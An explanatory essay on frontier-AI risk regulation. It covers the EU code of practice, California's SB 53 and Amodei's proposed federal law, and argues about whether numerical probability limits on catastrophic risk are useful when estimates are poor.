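The EU treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The threshold only identifies models that need closer attention, since a large amount of computing doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and most of the leading ones have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

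The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company must define measurable tiers based on its models' abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk to these definitions, but does not have to. It must explain why the tiers mark the boundary of acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with developing or releasing the model.

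The company also has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, though it may do so in words rather than numbers. Under the code, as under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the provider chooses the acceptable level of risk and has to justify it. But under the code, the Commission's AI Office reads the justification and can compare it with those of other developers. If one company's tiers allow far more dangerous models than another's, the office can ask why, even without its own numerical limit.

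California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't specify what probability makes a risk "material". Large developers must publish how they identify models that could pose such a risk and how they reduce it, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state.

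A limit on risk needs both a severity and a probability. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, an incident that kills 50 people causes an average of 0.005 deaths a year, and one that kills 7 million, roughly the number of confirmed deaths from COVID-19, causes an average of 700. The word "catastrophic" can cover both. Anthropic notes that its policy uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and that it deals with California's lower threshold in separate documents.

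### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a proposed federal law on frontier models. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The law would also slow AI progress, in particular by making developers wait before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

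The plan as reported gives no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure, so that officials can't block models arbitrarily or in secret. A procedure can ensure that officials hear evidence and give reasons, but two officials who follow it could still disagree about whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good objection to treating a forecast such as 25% as fixed, but not to setting a limit. The risk from a reactor also depends on how people design and run it, which is why regulators thought a limit could influence those decisions.

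A rule that doesn't state a probability can still depend on an assumption about one. Amodei has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example, delaying the model for 60 days would lead to about 820 more deaths. If the developer used the time to halve the added chance of an attack, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused in the first year only if that chance had been above about 1 in 600. A legislator who votes for the wait on these grounds is assuming that the danger is at least that large.

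Anthropic has adopted some of the plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

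Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Critics of the Trump administration had already raised a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called it foolish to claim no regulation is needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

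The charge has some merit, since a large company can afford evaluators and testing more easily than a small one. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own models, which would be an odd thing to want if the company sought only an advantage. The risk of capture is greatest where the law is vague. If Congress left "unacceptable" undefined, the companies with the most expertise would have the most influence over its meaning.

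### Whether a number helps when the estimates are poor

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. It also lets a company compare dangers. If a developer spends heavily to prevent a 1 in a million chance of a biological attack but ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack, expressing both risks in the same units makes the mistake visible, even if each estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

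Recent experience with capability thresholds gives this argument only partial support. When OpenAI found that Astra might be nearing its Critical level, it strengthened its monitoring, which took about 20% more computing according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The threshold seems to have made the company do something expensive, but OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a limit that a company can rewrite on its own constrains it only weakly, whether the limit is on capability or probability.

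Opponents argue that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. The OECD account warns of a "quantification bias" that can hide the value judgements behind a probability. A number is also easy to manipulate. Suppose an assessor divides a biological attack into five steps, from having the idea to releasing the agent. If each step has a 20% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. At 10% each, which may seem just as reasonable, it is 1 in 100,000. A company that needed to get below 1 in 10,000 could do so by choosing 10%, without telling an obvious lie.

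Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different person to assess each step, preferably with outsiders involved, to make it harder for anyone to adjust the total to get the answer they want. This wouldn't help if everyone had overlooked another route to the same attack, or if the steps were linked, for example because a group skilled enough to complete one could probably complete the rest. A company could also divide a single danger into several and meet a separate limit for each. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. They did this to simplify licensing, but a combined limit also prevents companies from gaining anything by dividing up a danger.

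A company can manipulate its probability estimates, but it has at least as much room to manipulate a "strong argument" that risk will not rise "significantly". An outsider can examine five estimates of 10% and say which one is too low. It is much harder to show that an argument is too weak when nobody has said how strong it needs to be. Probability estimates are therefore more useful for exposing a company's reasoning than for settling whether its model is safe.

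This favours a rule that works differently above and below the limit. An estimate above it would stop the release until the developer had reduced the risk or convinced the regulator that the estimate was wrong. With an estimate below it, the developer would still need the required safeguards and an outside review before approval. The regulator should also get its own estimates, because a company that knows the limit has a reason to aim for an estimate just below it. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and independent assessors gave estimates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 50, averaging them would hide the most important finding, that nobody yet knows enough to say whether the model meets the limit.
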